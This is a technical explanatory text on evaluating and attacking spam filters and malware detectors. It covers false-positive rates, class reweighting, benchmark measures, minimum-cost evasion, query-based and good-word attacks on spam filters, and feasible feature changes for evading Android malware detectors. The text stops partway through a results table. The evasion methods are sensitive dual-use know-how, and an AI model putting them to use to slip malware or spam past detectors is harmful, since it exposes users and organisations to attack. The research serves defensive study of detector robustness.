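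With λ at 999, blocking one legitimate message counts as much as missing 999 spam messages, which is why almost every version of the filter did worse than no filter. One version caught 74% of the spam with a precision of 99.4%. It missed 126 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones, for a weighted total of 126 + 2 × 999 = 2,124. Without a filter, all 481 spam messages would have got through, for a total of 481.

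Similarly, the detector is worth using on the million files only if the 950 malicious files it catches would have done more harm than its false alarms do. At an FPR of 1%, a missed malicious file must do at least 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. At 0.1%, it only has to do about as much. A company might well accept ten false alarms to stop one ransomware infection, though few people would accept losing ten emails to avoid seeing one advertisement.

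Developers often do not know how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed spam message. Fawcett argues that only a filter's users can judge this, and that the filter should let them set the balance themselves. He also calculated that if a false alarm is ten times as harmful, varying the share of spam from 32% to 90% covers 44% of the range of possible conditions, where a condition combines the share of spam with the relative harm of the two errors. The best filter may differ from one end of that span to the other.

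Malware researchers usually set a limit on the FPR, such as 1% or 0.1%, instead of estimating how much harm false positives and missed malware do. The limit still implies a judgement about the relative harm of the two errors. Fawcett noted that the organisers of a 2003 data-mining contest required spam filters to have an FPR of at most 1% but gave no reason for the figure.

### Reweighting and resampling

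A model trained on 1,000 malicious and 999,000 benign files could be right 99.9% of the time by calling every file benign. Developers therefore often give the rare class more influence during training. Reweighting multiplies the penalty for errors on malware. Herzog and colleagues weight malicious apps by the ratio of benign to malicious apps in their training data, which is roughly eight to one. Resampling repeats malicious examples or removes benign ones. Including each malicious file eight times adds the same total penalty as giving it a weight of eight.

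Either method makes the model more likely to classify an item as malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in the training data, recall rose and precision fell for both detectors. At a fixed threshold, the extra false alarms raise the false positive rate.

Resampling also affects calibration. A model is calibrated if its scores are accurate probabilities, so that 90% of items scored 0.9 are malicious. A model trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign files starts from odds of 1 to 1. If only 0.1% of live files are malicious, it should start from 1 to 999, so its odds are 999 times too high. A file with a score of 0.99 appears to have odds of 99 to 1, but the true odds are 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%. Reweighting creates the same problem because it also changes the starting odds.

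Dividing the odds by 999 corrects the scores, provided that the malicious and benign files in training resemble those in live traffic. Evasion breaks this condition because it changes what malware looks like. The correction lowers every score but keeps the scores in the same order, so it makes no difference to an operator who chooses the threshold by measuring the false positive rate (FPR), but it matters to one who uses the cost formula or leaves the threshold at 0.5.

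Pendlebury and colleagues argue that changing the training ratio can do more than moving the threshold, because retraining can change the shape of the boundary between the classes, whereas a new threshold only shifts it. They suggest starting from the live ratio and removing benign apps in steps until half of the training set is malware. At each step, developers train a detector and test it on newer apps with a realistic class ratio. Developers then keep the detector that does best on their chosen measure, such as recall, while staying within an error limit, such as a maximum FPR.

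Removing benign files at random from the test set does not bias the FPR, which depends only on benign files, but it makes the estimate less reliable. An FPR of 0.1% amounts to ten false positives in a test set with 10,000 benign files, but only one in a set with 1,000. The 0.08% FPR measured on Ling-Spam came from two misclassified messages.

### Measuring attack success at a fixed false-positive rate

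Now suppose malware authors alter their files so that the company's detector misses 60% of the malicious files it used to catch. At an FPR of 0.1%, it catches 380 malicious files instead of 950, so its TPR falls from 95% to 38%. The benign files have not changed, so there are still 999 false alarms, and precision drops from 48.7% to 27.6%. The company sees 1,379 alarms instead of 1,949. Without knowing the true labels, it might assume there was less malware that week.

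The attack success rate here is 60%. Like Herzog and colleagues, most researchers count only malware that the detector caught before the attack, since a file that was already getting through does not need to be altered. The remaining detection rate is:

TPR after the attack = TPR before the attack × (1 − attack success rate)

The attack success rate is informative only alongside the FPR and the original TPR, because a bad detector can also have a low rate. Attacks never succeed against a detector that flags every file, but its FPR is 100%. Another detector might have a TPR of only 40%, and attacks might hide just 5% of the malware it would otherwise detect. It would catch 38% of the altered malware, the same as the company's detector, but miss far more unaltered malware.

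Choosing a lower false positive rate (FPR) also makes the attack easier. The operator lowers the FPR by raising the threshold, which leaves each malicious file that is still detected closer to it. If the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a file with a score of 0.95 needs to lose only 0.05 to get through, instead of 0.45. The same alterations will then usually hide a larger share of the detected malware.

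In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) measured how the false positive rate (FPR) limit affects attacks on a detector that turns Windows programs into images and that its developers update every month. Against a version trained to resist attacks, a white-box attacker who changed the image slightly succeeded on average 18% of the time at an FPR of 2%, 27% at 1% and 40% at 0.5%. The same attack always succeeded against the undefended detector, whatever the limit. The attack changed the images directly, without checking that a working program could produce them, so these figures are not estimates of how much real malware would get through.

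Comparing detectors is also difficult because each detects different malware. A detector that catches only the most obvious files may have a low attack success rate because those files are hard to disguise. Li and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each of their nine models so that all had the same FPR, and attacked only the malware that every model detected. For August 2024, this left 453 files at an FPR of 2% but only 97 at 0.5%.

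Their method is fair to each model but leaves out the malware that weaker models miss. Li and colleagues therefore also report each model's TPR on all unaltered malware, and two of their defences show why this is necessary. These defences reduced the success rate of a more realistic attack, which alters the program itself, from 13% to 5% and 3%. But the defence that reached 3% had a TPR 32% to 44% below that of the undefended model, while the other lost at most 4%.

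Their thresholds also depend on limited benign data. The researchers had 16,000 benign files, taken from fresh copies of Windows and common applications, and used less than half of them to set the thresholds. At an FPR of 0.5%, fewer than 40 of those files can have exceeded the threshold. A company whose computers run less common software might see a different FPR at the same setting.

### What accuracy, F1 and ROC area can hide

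The attack barely changes the accuracy of the company's detector, which is the share of all its verdicts that are correct. Accuracy falls from 99.90% to 99.84%, although the detector now misses 620 malicious files instead of 50, because nearly all the verdicts are the 998,001 correct ones on benign files. A detector that flagged nothing would be slightly more accurate than the company's detector was even before the attack, with 1,000 errors instead of 1,049.

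F1 leaves out correctly passed benign files, so it does show the damage, falling from 0.64 to 0.32. But it depends on the class ratio. If the company had tested the same detector on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files, F1 would have fallen from 0.97 to 0.55, so an F1 score from a balanced test can't be compared with one from a realistic stream. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight. Androutsopoulos and colleagues decided against the wider family of measures that includes F1 because they saw no easy way to relate its weights to how much harm each kind of error does.

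Researchers also often report a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve is the chance that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one. Because each rate describes a single class, the curve looks the same whether malware is half of the stream or a thousandth of it. Arp and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data with a class ratio of 1 to 100. The ROC curve looks excellent, but a plot of precision against recall for the same scores shows that the detector would be impractical for many uses.

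The area under the ROC curve also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. If a detector scores 1% of benign files above all the malware and the other 99% below it, the area is 0.99, but the detector catches no malware at an FPR of 0.1%. An attack could therefore lower malware's scores to just below those of a small group of benign files and hardly change the area.

### EXE-Bench: a benchmark with several measures

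Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors in *EXE-Bench*. They trained all the models on the same files from EMBER, about 53% of which were malicious, and where possible set each model's threshold to give an FPR of 1%. They measured F1 on test files from the same collection, F1 on 125,921 files dated from 2019 to 2022 (with each period weighted by its number of files), robustness to attack, and speed.

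To measure robustness, Ponte and colleagues altered 5,000 programs from the test data in ways meant to keep them working. Their attacks overwrote unused parts of a file or inserted new content, some of it copied from benign programs. The attacks were black-box and could query the model up to 500 times per file. For each model, they plotted how many altered files it still detected against the number of changed bytes, and converted the area under the curve to a score between 0 and 1.

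| Model | F1, test files | F1, later files | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDNN | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The five models have almost equal F1 scores on the test files, but their robustness ranges from 0.80 to 0.01. The decision trees use EMBER's expert-designed features. The other four models are neural networks that read raw bytes, which ResNet18 first arranges as an image. Ponte and colleagues conclude that expert-designed features are still valuable for this task.

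The robustness score counts all altered malware that a model still detects and averages over changes of very different sizes, up to several megabytes, so it is not one minus the attack success rate. It also depends on the attacks chosen. BBDNN reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so much of the inserted content may have been in a part the network never examined. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of BBDNN's high score, and an attack aimed at the beginning of the file might do better.

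The F1 scores come from a balanced test, so they don't show how well a model would perform where malware is rare. A model with an F1 of 0.99 on these files has a TPR of about 99% at an FPR of 1%. In the company's stream, where one file in 1,000 is malicious, its precision would be 9% and its F1 about 0.17. The lower scores on later files are also hard to interpret. Ponte and colleagues kept the original thresholds, so a model may have missed more malware or raised more false alarms, and a change in the share of malware would also affect F1.

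Comparisons with the benchmark's certified models need particular care. These models classify many partial or randomly altered copies of a file and take a vote, which can guarantee that small changes to the file won't change the verdict. Adjusting the threshold could invalidate that guarantee, so Ponte and colleagues left these models' FPRs as they were and relied on F1 to reflect any extra false alarms. But F1 barely reflects them when 53% of the data is malware. If a model has a TPR of 99%, raising its FPR from 1% to 5% lowers F1 only from 0.99 to 0.97, but would add about 40,000 false alarms in the company's stream. The certified models were also too slow to attack directly, so the researchers tested them with files altered to fool other models.

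Ponte and colleagues rank the models by the average of the four measures, so speed counts as much as robustness. Leaving out speed moves one certified model from 22nd place to 4th, so a buyer who cares little about speed would have a different shortlist. The decision trees come first overall and, according to the ROC curve, still detect nearly all unaltered malware at an FPR of 0.1%, but their robustness score is for a threshold set at an FPR of 1%. The company in the example would need the stricter threshold to keep its false alarms manageable, and the malware it detects would then be closer to the decision boundary than in the benchmark.

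## How an attacker finds the cheapest evasion

A spammer can usually get a message past a filter in many ways, some of which spoil the message more than others. Researchers model this choice with a cost function, which assigns every possible alteration of a malicious item a number that can represent work, money or lost effectiveness. The minimum-cost evasion is the lowest-cost altered version that the detector labels benign. Defenders also want to know this cost, because a filter that one extra word can defeat offers much less protection than one that takes hundreds of extra words to defeat.

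Much of the later research uses a cost function that Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proposed:

cost = a₁|x′₁ − x₁| + a₂|x′₂ − x₂| + … + aₙ|x′ₙ − xₙ|

Here x is the original feature vector, x′ is the altered one, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. A binary feature can only change by 0 or 1, so it adds either 0 or aᵢ to the total cost. If every aᵢ is 1, the total cost is the number of changed features, called the Hamming distance.

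### The gap an attacker has to close

A year earlier, Dalvi and colleagues had worked out the cheapest evasion of a naive Bayes filter as part of their two-player game. Each player in the game tries to maximise an average payoff:

filter's payoff = value of its verdicts − cost of measuring the features

spammer's payoff = value of the spam that gets through − cost of the alterations

Measuring the features of an email takes almost no effort, so the measurement term can be ignored for spam. In the experiments, the filter gains 1 for every message it classifies correctly. It loses 1 for every spam message it misses and 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for every legitimate message it blocks. The spammer gains 20 for every spam message that gets through.

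With a penalty of 10, blocking a message instead of passing it gains 2 if the message is spam and loses 11 if it is legitimate, so the filter should block only when the odds of spam are above 5.5 to 1.

In the logarithmic form of naive Bayes, each feature adds its log odds to a sum. A feature's log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in spam to its probability in legitimate mail. The attacker has to close the gap, which is the amount by which this sum exceeds the logarithm of the threshold. The invented email with "free" and "remove" had odds of 38 to 1, so its gap is ln 38 − ln 5.5, or about 1.9. Adding the single word "university" lowers the sum by about 2.5, which is enough to close the gap.

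When one word is not enough, the spammer has to choose a combination of changes. Dalvi and colleagues write this as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each possible change gets a variable δ, which is 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 if not:

minimise the sum of cost × δ, subject to: the sum of gain × δ ≥ gap

The gain from a change is how much it lowers the log odds. The spammer can give each feature at most one new value. If the minimum cost exceeds the value of evasion, the spammer sends the message unaltered.

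This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone packing a bag must choose the most valuable set of objects within a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### A small example

Suppose the gap is 5 and three changes are possible. Change A closes 4 of it at a cost of 2, B closes 3 at a cost of 2, and C closes all 5 at a cost of 3. Without C, the attacker needs both A and B, at a total cost of 4, so the cheapest evasion is C alone.

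If the attacker could make part of a change, they would make all of A and a fifth of C, at a cost of 2 + 0.6 = 2.6, because A gains 2 points per unit of cost, compared with 1.67 for C and 1.5 for B. But an attacker can't add a fifth of a word to an email. Rounding down to A alone falls one point short, and rounding up to both A and C works but costs 5.

Allowing fractions in the calculation can also make an unprofitable attack look worthwhile. If evasion is worth 2.8 to the attacker, a calculated cost of 2.6 implies a small profit, but the true minimum cost is 3, so the attacker would take a loss.

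Dalvi and colleagues solve the problem with dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the answers. The method goes through the changes one at a time and records the lowest cost of gaining at least 1 point, at least 2 points, and so on up to the gap.

| Changes considered | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | impossible |
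| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

To fill in the last entry of the second row, the method compares reaching a gain of 5 with and without B. It is impossible without B. With B, the first 3 points cost 2 and the other 2 points cost another 2, as the first row shows, for a total of 4. In the third row, C alone provides all 5 points at a cost of 3.

Real log odds are not whole numbers, so the method rounds them first. Finer rounding gives a more accurate answer but a longer table. The work grows in proportion to the size of the rounded gap and the number of values the features can take, which is manageable for an email. Some cases need no table. In the example, no change gains more than 2 points per unit of cost, so closing a gap of 5 must cost at least 2.5. If evasion is worth less than that to the attacker, they can give up immediately. If all changes cost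 the same, the attacker can make the most effective ones first until the gap closes.

The table works because naive Bayes adds up separate contributions. In a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, the effect of one change can depend on the others. For such cases, *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) describes an exact method, uniform-cost search. It starts with the original feature vector, tries every permitted single change, and then repeats this with the cheapest altered version it has not yet explored. Because it examines versions in order of cost, the first one the classifier accepts as legitimate is the cheapest. The method works with any classifier, but each extra binary feature can double the number of versions, so the search stops at a fixed limit.

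### A filter that expects the attack

Dalvi and colleagues also designed a filter that assumes spammers will choose the cheapest evasion. When a message x′ arrives, the filter considers every spam message that a spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

probability of x′ in altered spam = sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged, either because the old filter would have passed it or because disguising it would have cost too much. Checking every possible original would take too long, so the filter considers only those that differ from x′ in one feature, which worked well in the experiments.

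The researchers tested three attacks on the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam. Depending on the attack, the spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. Before any attack, plain naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. The table shows the results with a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message.

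| Attack | Spam missed by plain filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 0 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the plain filter, but the adversary-aware filter fully countered this attack. Using synonyms harmed the plain filter least but was the hardest attack to counter. The pattern was similar at a penalty of 1,000. Before the attack, the plain filter missed 165 spam messages. After words were added, it missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

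These results are close to a best case, because the new filter is built on an exact model of the spammer's behavior and the spammer does not know that the filter has changed. If the old filter would have blocked a spam message but a few extra words would have disguised it, a spammer who follows the model would never send it unaltered. The formula therefore gives the unaltered message zero probability of occurring in spam, and the new filter passes it. Dalvi and colleagues point out that this lets through legitimate messages that happen to look like spam. But a spammer who made no changes at all would also get through, and in the added-words test this applies to all 387 spam messages that the plain filter had caught.

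### When both sides keep adapting

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds on Ling-Spam, with spammers who could only add words. In each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes model on the current filter's classifications and uses it to choose new words, and the filter then adapts to the altered spam. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached a stable point, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values.

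The alternation occurs because spammers' use of a word changes how the next model treats it. Suppose "university" is typical of legitimate mail, so spammers add it to their messages. It soon becomes common in spam, so the next model treats it as a sign of spam and spammers stop using it. The word then becomes rare in spam again, so the following model treats it as a sign of legitimate mail and spammers return to it.

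In game theory, the natural alternative is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible. Finding an equilibrium is usually impractical, though, because the filter has so many possible strategies. With n binary features there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a filter can label each in two ways, so five features allow more than four billion filters.

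Dalvi and colleagues defend their assumption that each player knows the other's costs and values by arguing that each side can make a rough guess. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, consider the assumption unrealistic for security, where opponents have good reason to hide their plans. Their filter treats the attacker's costs and beliefs as uncertain. It simulates many attackers with different values, works out the best attack for each, and counts how often message x becomes message x′. These frequencies are the weights in the sum over possible originals, whereas Dalvi's formula allows only weights of 0 or 1. If some simulated attackers would leave a message alone, the unaltered message keeps some probability of being spam, which reduces the problem with unaltered spam. The defender still has to decide which attackers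 to simulate.

Another approach, in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), lets the attacker see the new filter before choosing what kind of data to send. "Pessimistic" means assuming that when several responses are equally good for the attacker, the attacker picks the one that is worst for the filter. The model handles binary features directly. However, its attacker can generate any data, so the results depend heavily on the data the attacker starts from. The model predicted attackers' behaviour accurately when they started from existing malicious data.

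### Attackers who learn by asking

Lowd and Meek rejected a different assumption of Dalvi's, that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker knows which features the filter uses and what each change costs, and has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. To learn more, the attacker has to submit messages and see which ones get blocked, as a spammer could do with a test account. The attacker wants a cheap evasion and does not need a full copy of the filter. To keep the number of queries reasonable, Lowd and Meek require that it grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features, such as the square or cube.

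If a linear classifier such as naive Bayes uses only real-valued features, an attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. The attacker takes a blocked message and changes it one feature at a time to match one that passes, until the verdict flips. This produces two vectors that differ in one feature and lie on opposite sides of the filter's boundary. Starting near the boundary, the attacker then measures how far each feature has to move before the verdict changes. The shorter the distance, the larger the feature's weight. Since cost and score both change in proportion to the size of an alteration, the cheapest evasion puts all the change into the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

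That solution assumes that a feature's value can change as much as necessary. The share of capital letters in an email cannot exceed 100%, so a real attacker might reach the limit and have to change a second feature.

Binary features make the problem harder because the attacker cannot change them gradually to measure their weights. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof uses a filter whose threshold and weights are all whole numbers, except that one feature has a weight between 0 and 1. That feature can change the verdict only if the weights of the other features present add up to exactly the threshold. Deciding whether any combination of those weights does so is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

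This result does not protect the filter, because an attacker can find an evasion that needs few changes without knowing which features matter. If all changes count equally, Lowd and Meek's method is guaranteed to find an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts with the message that passes the filter and treats every difference from the intended spam as a change. It then undoes any change and replaces any two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. It stops when neither step works.

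The guarantee holds because the attacker could still improve any result with more than twice as many changes as the cheapest evasion. The two weakest changes in such a result would together gain less than the strongest change in the cheapest evasion, so the attacker could replace those two with that one. In the small example, with every cost set to 1, an attacker who starts with A and B cannot drop either but can replace both with C.

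In the proof, cost is the number of changes, so the proof doesn't apply if some changes cost more than others. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) say in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* that the guarantee also covers unequal costs, but Lowd and Meek didn't prove that.

### How well queries work against a spam filter

Lowd and Meek tested their method on two linear filters with almost 290,000 binary features. They trained the filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy model, which has the same form but chooses its weights to predict the labels as well as possible. Both had an FPR of 10%, which is high partly because users labelled messages inconsistently.

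The simulated attacker could change only ordinary English words, from either a 23,000-word dictionary or a list of the 1,000 most common in the training mail. The researchers also calculated the true minimum cost for comparison.

| Filter and word list | Median changes | Median cost compared with minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.14 times | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.11 times | 25,000 |
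| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.17 times | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.11 times | 10,000 |

No evasion needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, well within the guaranteed limit of twice the minimum. Using the shorter list reduced the number of queries by more than 90%, but evading naive Bayes then took about 50% more changes. Some messages needed far more changes than the median, including one that needed 761.

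The figures also exclude failed attempts. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the maximum entropy filter, swapping words in the body of the message never changed the verdict, so the attack could not begin. Lowd and Meek expect that a real attacker could usually succeed by starting with a different pair of messages.

### Lists of good words

A spammer who sends millions of messages would rather have one list of words that works for most of them than a separate solution for each. Lowd and Meek studied such lists in a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), using the same kinds of filter. They measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

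Some of the attacks used no queries. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because real spammers were already padding their mail with random words. Common English words helped, but the spammer needed from about 850 to over 2,000 of them. Words that are much more common in public English texts than in spam worked far better. The table compares the best list of this kind with lists based on queries. One query-based attack stops once it has found enough helpful words, while the other keeps searching for the most effective ones.

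| How the attacker chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes (queries) | Words needed, maximum entropy (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare public texts with spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Use the first helpful words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Search for the most helpful words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The first row makes the attacker look slightly more effective than they would be, because a spammer without queries would not know which public text to use. A collection of news articles was the best source of words for attacking naive Bayes but the worst for attacking the maximum entropy filter, where the attacker needed 735 words from it.

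The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to attack with queries. At the same FPR, it missed 31% less unaltered spam. However, it relied more heavily on individual words. Its most favourable feature could close 63% of the gap between a typical blocked message's score and the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained it to use smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, though it was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. They also briefly tried an FPR of 5% and found both filters easier to evade, as expected when blocked messages lie closer to the threshold.

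Whether thousands of queries are worthwhile depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Giving random wrong answers would not help the defender much, since the attacker could repeat each query and use the most common answer. It would also misclassify more ordinary mail.

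The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. In a separate test, spammers added up to 100 words per message from a list of 1,000. Depending on how the spammers had compiled the list, naive Bayes let through 63% or 87% of the spam it had been blocking, and the maximum entropy filter let through over 99%. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The test did not include spammers who then searched for new words to use against the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek assume that a filter's operator can retrain it faster than spammers can find new words.

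### Swapping one feature for another

Li and Vorobeychik object that the usual cost function exaggerates the cost of many attacks. If a spammer replaces "money" with "cash", one binary feature goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The cost function counts two changes, although the message still makes the same offer. Misspelling "clearance" as "claerance" also counts as two changes, although most readers would understand it.

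Their alternative first appeared in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014). It gives each feature i a set of acceptable substitutes, Fᵢ, which includes the feature itself:

cost = sum over i of the smallest aᵢ|x′ⱼ − xᵢ|, where j is a member of Fᵢ that the attacker has changed

The formula matches each original feature with a changed feature that can take its place. Suppose "money" and "cash" are substitutes, each with a cost weight of 1, and the original message contains only "money". If the spammer swaps the words, "cash" now has the value 1 that "money" had, so the difference for "money" is zero. The difference for "cash" is also zero, because "money" now has the value 0 that "cash" had. The table compares the two cost functions.

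| Alteration | Usual cost | Substitution cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "money" | 1 | 1 |
| Add "cash" and keep "money" | 1 | 1 |
| Replace "money" with "cash" | 2 | 0 |

Zero is probably too low, because a misspelled word may make the reader suspicious and synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues counted each synonym as one unit, a value between the two figures in the last row.

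In the 2014 paper, Li and Vorobeychik simulated attacks on filters trained on the Enron emails, treating words that differ by a few letters as substitutes. The new cost function greatly lowered the cost of attacks, and the saving grew with the number of substitutes available. Their attacker has a limited budget and sends the original message if every evasion found exceeds it, so lower costs let more altered spam through. In the 2018 paper, the filters' error rates rose as the researchers allowed changes of up to two, three and then four letters.

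Substitution also affects how many features a filter should use. Developers often shorten the word list to keep the model from learning accidental patterns in the training data. But a short list makes it easier for an attacker to find a substitute that is not on it. For example, if the list contains "money" but not "cash", replacing "money" with "cash" removes a sign of spam and adds nothing that the filter counts. In the Enron experiments, the filter with the lowest error tended to use more words under attack than on unaltered mail.

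One remedy is to combine each set of substitutes into a single feature, which is 1 if any of them is present. Swapping "money" for "cash" then has no effect on the vector. This often beat earlier game-based methods on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. It also requires the developer to think of the substitutes before the spammer does. Li and Vorobeychik got better results by choosing the filter's weights and predicting the attacker's responses in one large optimisation problem. That method can handle only dozens of features, so for filters with thousands, they repeatedly retrained the filter on simulated attacks instead.

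## Which binary features an attacker can change

Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer could add or delete any ordinary English word, and the result was still an email. Malware authors have less freedom. If an app makes money by sending text messages, deleting its permission to send them may get it past the detector, but the app then earns nothing. The usual cost function can rule out this deletion by giving it an infinite cost. But it adds up a separate cost for each feature, so it can't represent a rule that makes one feature depend on another.

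Researchers therefore also define a feasible set of all the vectors the attacker could produce from the original without breaking the malware. Let x be the original vector and x′ an altered one, with every entry 0 or 1. The following rules describe most feasible sets.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Add-only: feature i can appear but not disappear | x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ |
| Removable: feature i can disappear | x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ |
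| Fixed: the malware needs feature i as it is | x′ᵢ = xᵢ |
| Linked: feature i implies feature j | x′ᵢ ≤ x′ⱼ |
| Linked: exactly one feature in a group is 1 | x′ᵢ + x′ⱼ + … = 1 |

A feature that can change in both directions needs no formula. The formula for an implication works because it excludes only the combination in which feature i is present and feature j is absent.

"Exactly one" groups arise when developers split a multiple-choice property into binary features, one for each option. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool that treats a vector as invalid if such a group contains no 1, more than one 1, or any value other than 0 and 1. Switching from one option to another takes two flips, so the Hamming distance is 2. The tool gives unrealistic vectors less weight instead of discarding them, so an impossible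 vector can still add to an attack's measured success.

### A six-feature example

Suppose an app sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, and a linear detector flags any app that scores above 2. The features and weights are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Original value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission to send texts | +3 | 1 | Fixed: x′₁ = x₁ |
| 2. Address of a known malicious server | +1 | 1 | Removable: x′₂ ≤ x₂ |
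| 3. Permission to read the precise location | −3 | 0 | Add-only, and implies feature 4: x′₃ ≤ x′₄ |
| 4. At least one location permission | +1 | 0 | Add-only: x′₄ ≥ x₄ |
| 5. Built for an old version of Android | +1 | 1 | One of a pair: x′₅ + x′₆ = 1 |
| 6. Built for a recent version of Android | −1 | 0 | One of a pair: x′₅ + x′₆ = 1 |

The original app scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Two single flips would each lower the score to 2 and fool the detector, but neither produces working malware. Deleting feature 1 leaves an app that cannot send texts. Adding feature 3 alone gives a vector that no app could have, because an app with permission to read the precise location has, by definition, at least one location permission. Adding features 3 and 4 together is feasible, but the score is then 3 and the detector still flags the app.

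Feasible evasion takes at least three flips. The attacker can add both location features and move to a new server, or switch the Android version and move to a new server. Of the 64 possible vectors, 12 are feasible, and four of those evade the detector. One flip would appear to be enough in a test that ignored the rules, while evasion would appear impossible if the test allowed only additions, because the attacker could neither drop the server address nor switch versions.

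### Why attacks designed for images fit badly

An attack on an image classifier can change thousands of pixels very slightly, using the gradient to choose whether to lighten or darken each one. A binary feature can't be changed slightly, because an app either requests a permission or does not, and a value of 0.3 describes no app. The gradient is also less reliable for binary features because it measures the effect of a very small change. In a linear model, the gradient still gives the correct effect of a full flip, but in a neural network it may not, since other parts of the network can switch on or off as the feature goes from 0 to 1.

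An attacker can let the features take fractional values during the calculation and round them at the end, but rounding can undo the attack. Suppose the attacker needs to lower a score by 1.5, and adding any one of four benign features lowers it by 1, so adding any two would be enough. An image-style attack spreads the change and sets all four features to 0.4, which lowers the score by 1.6. Rounding to the nearest whole number sets all four back to 0, which restores the original malware. Random rounding turns each 0.4 into a 1 with 40% probability, so the attack succeeds about 52% of the time.

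### Finding a binary answer

The simplest solution is a greedy search. The attacker calculates the gradient, flips the permitted feature that seems to help most, recalculates, and repeats. Every intermediate vector is binary, so no rounding is needed. However, a greedy search evaluates only one flip at a time. In the six-feature example, the attacker has to add feature 4 before or together with feature 3, but feature 4 raises the score on its own, so the search would never add it.

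Relaxation lets feature values be fractions during the search and rounds them afterwards. It can consider many features at once, which helps when they work in combination. *HashTran-DNN* (2018) describes attacks that round the fractional answer to the nearest binary vector and allow only 11,863 features to be inserted. The researchers then rebuilt the altered apps and ran them to check that they were still malware.

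A direct search examines binary vectors within a Hamming budget, a limit on how many features can be flipped. Checking every combination would give an exact answer, but there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 features out of 10,000. Practical methods therefore check only promising combinations. For example, an attacker can make the malware's vector more like those of benign apps and query the detector after each change.

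### Greedy additions to Android apps

In 2016, Grosse and colleagues tested a greedy attack on Drebin features. At each step, the attack added the absent feature that, according to the gradient, would most increase the benign probability. It stopped when the network labelled the app benign, when no permitted addition seemed to help, or after 20 additions. The researchers chose 20 because the average app has 48 features, so 20 more would not look unusual.

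They allowed only additions, and only to the manifest, where a new feature takes one extra line and does not interfere with the code. This left 233,727 of the 545,333 features for an attacker to add. Across 35 networks, these additions let between 35% and 84% of the malware that a network had previously detected evade it. The table shows results for four of the networks.

| Units in each layer | Malware in training batches | FPR | Attack success rate | Average additions |
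|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 50% | 5.1% | 84% | 11.5 |
| 200, 200 | 10% | 0.3% | 78% | 11.0 |
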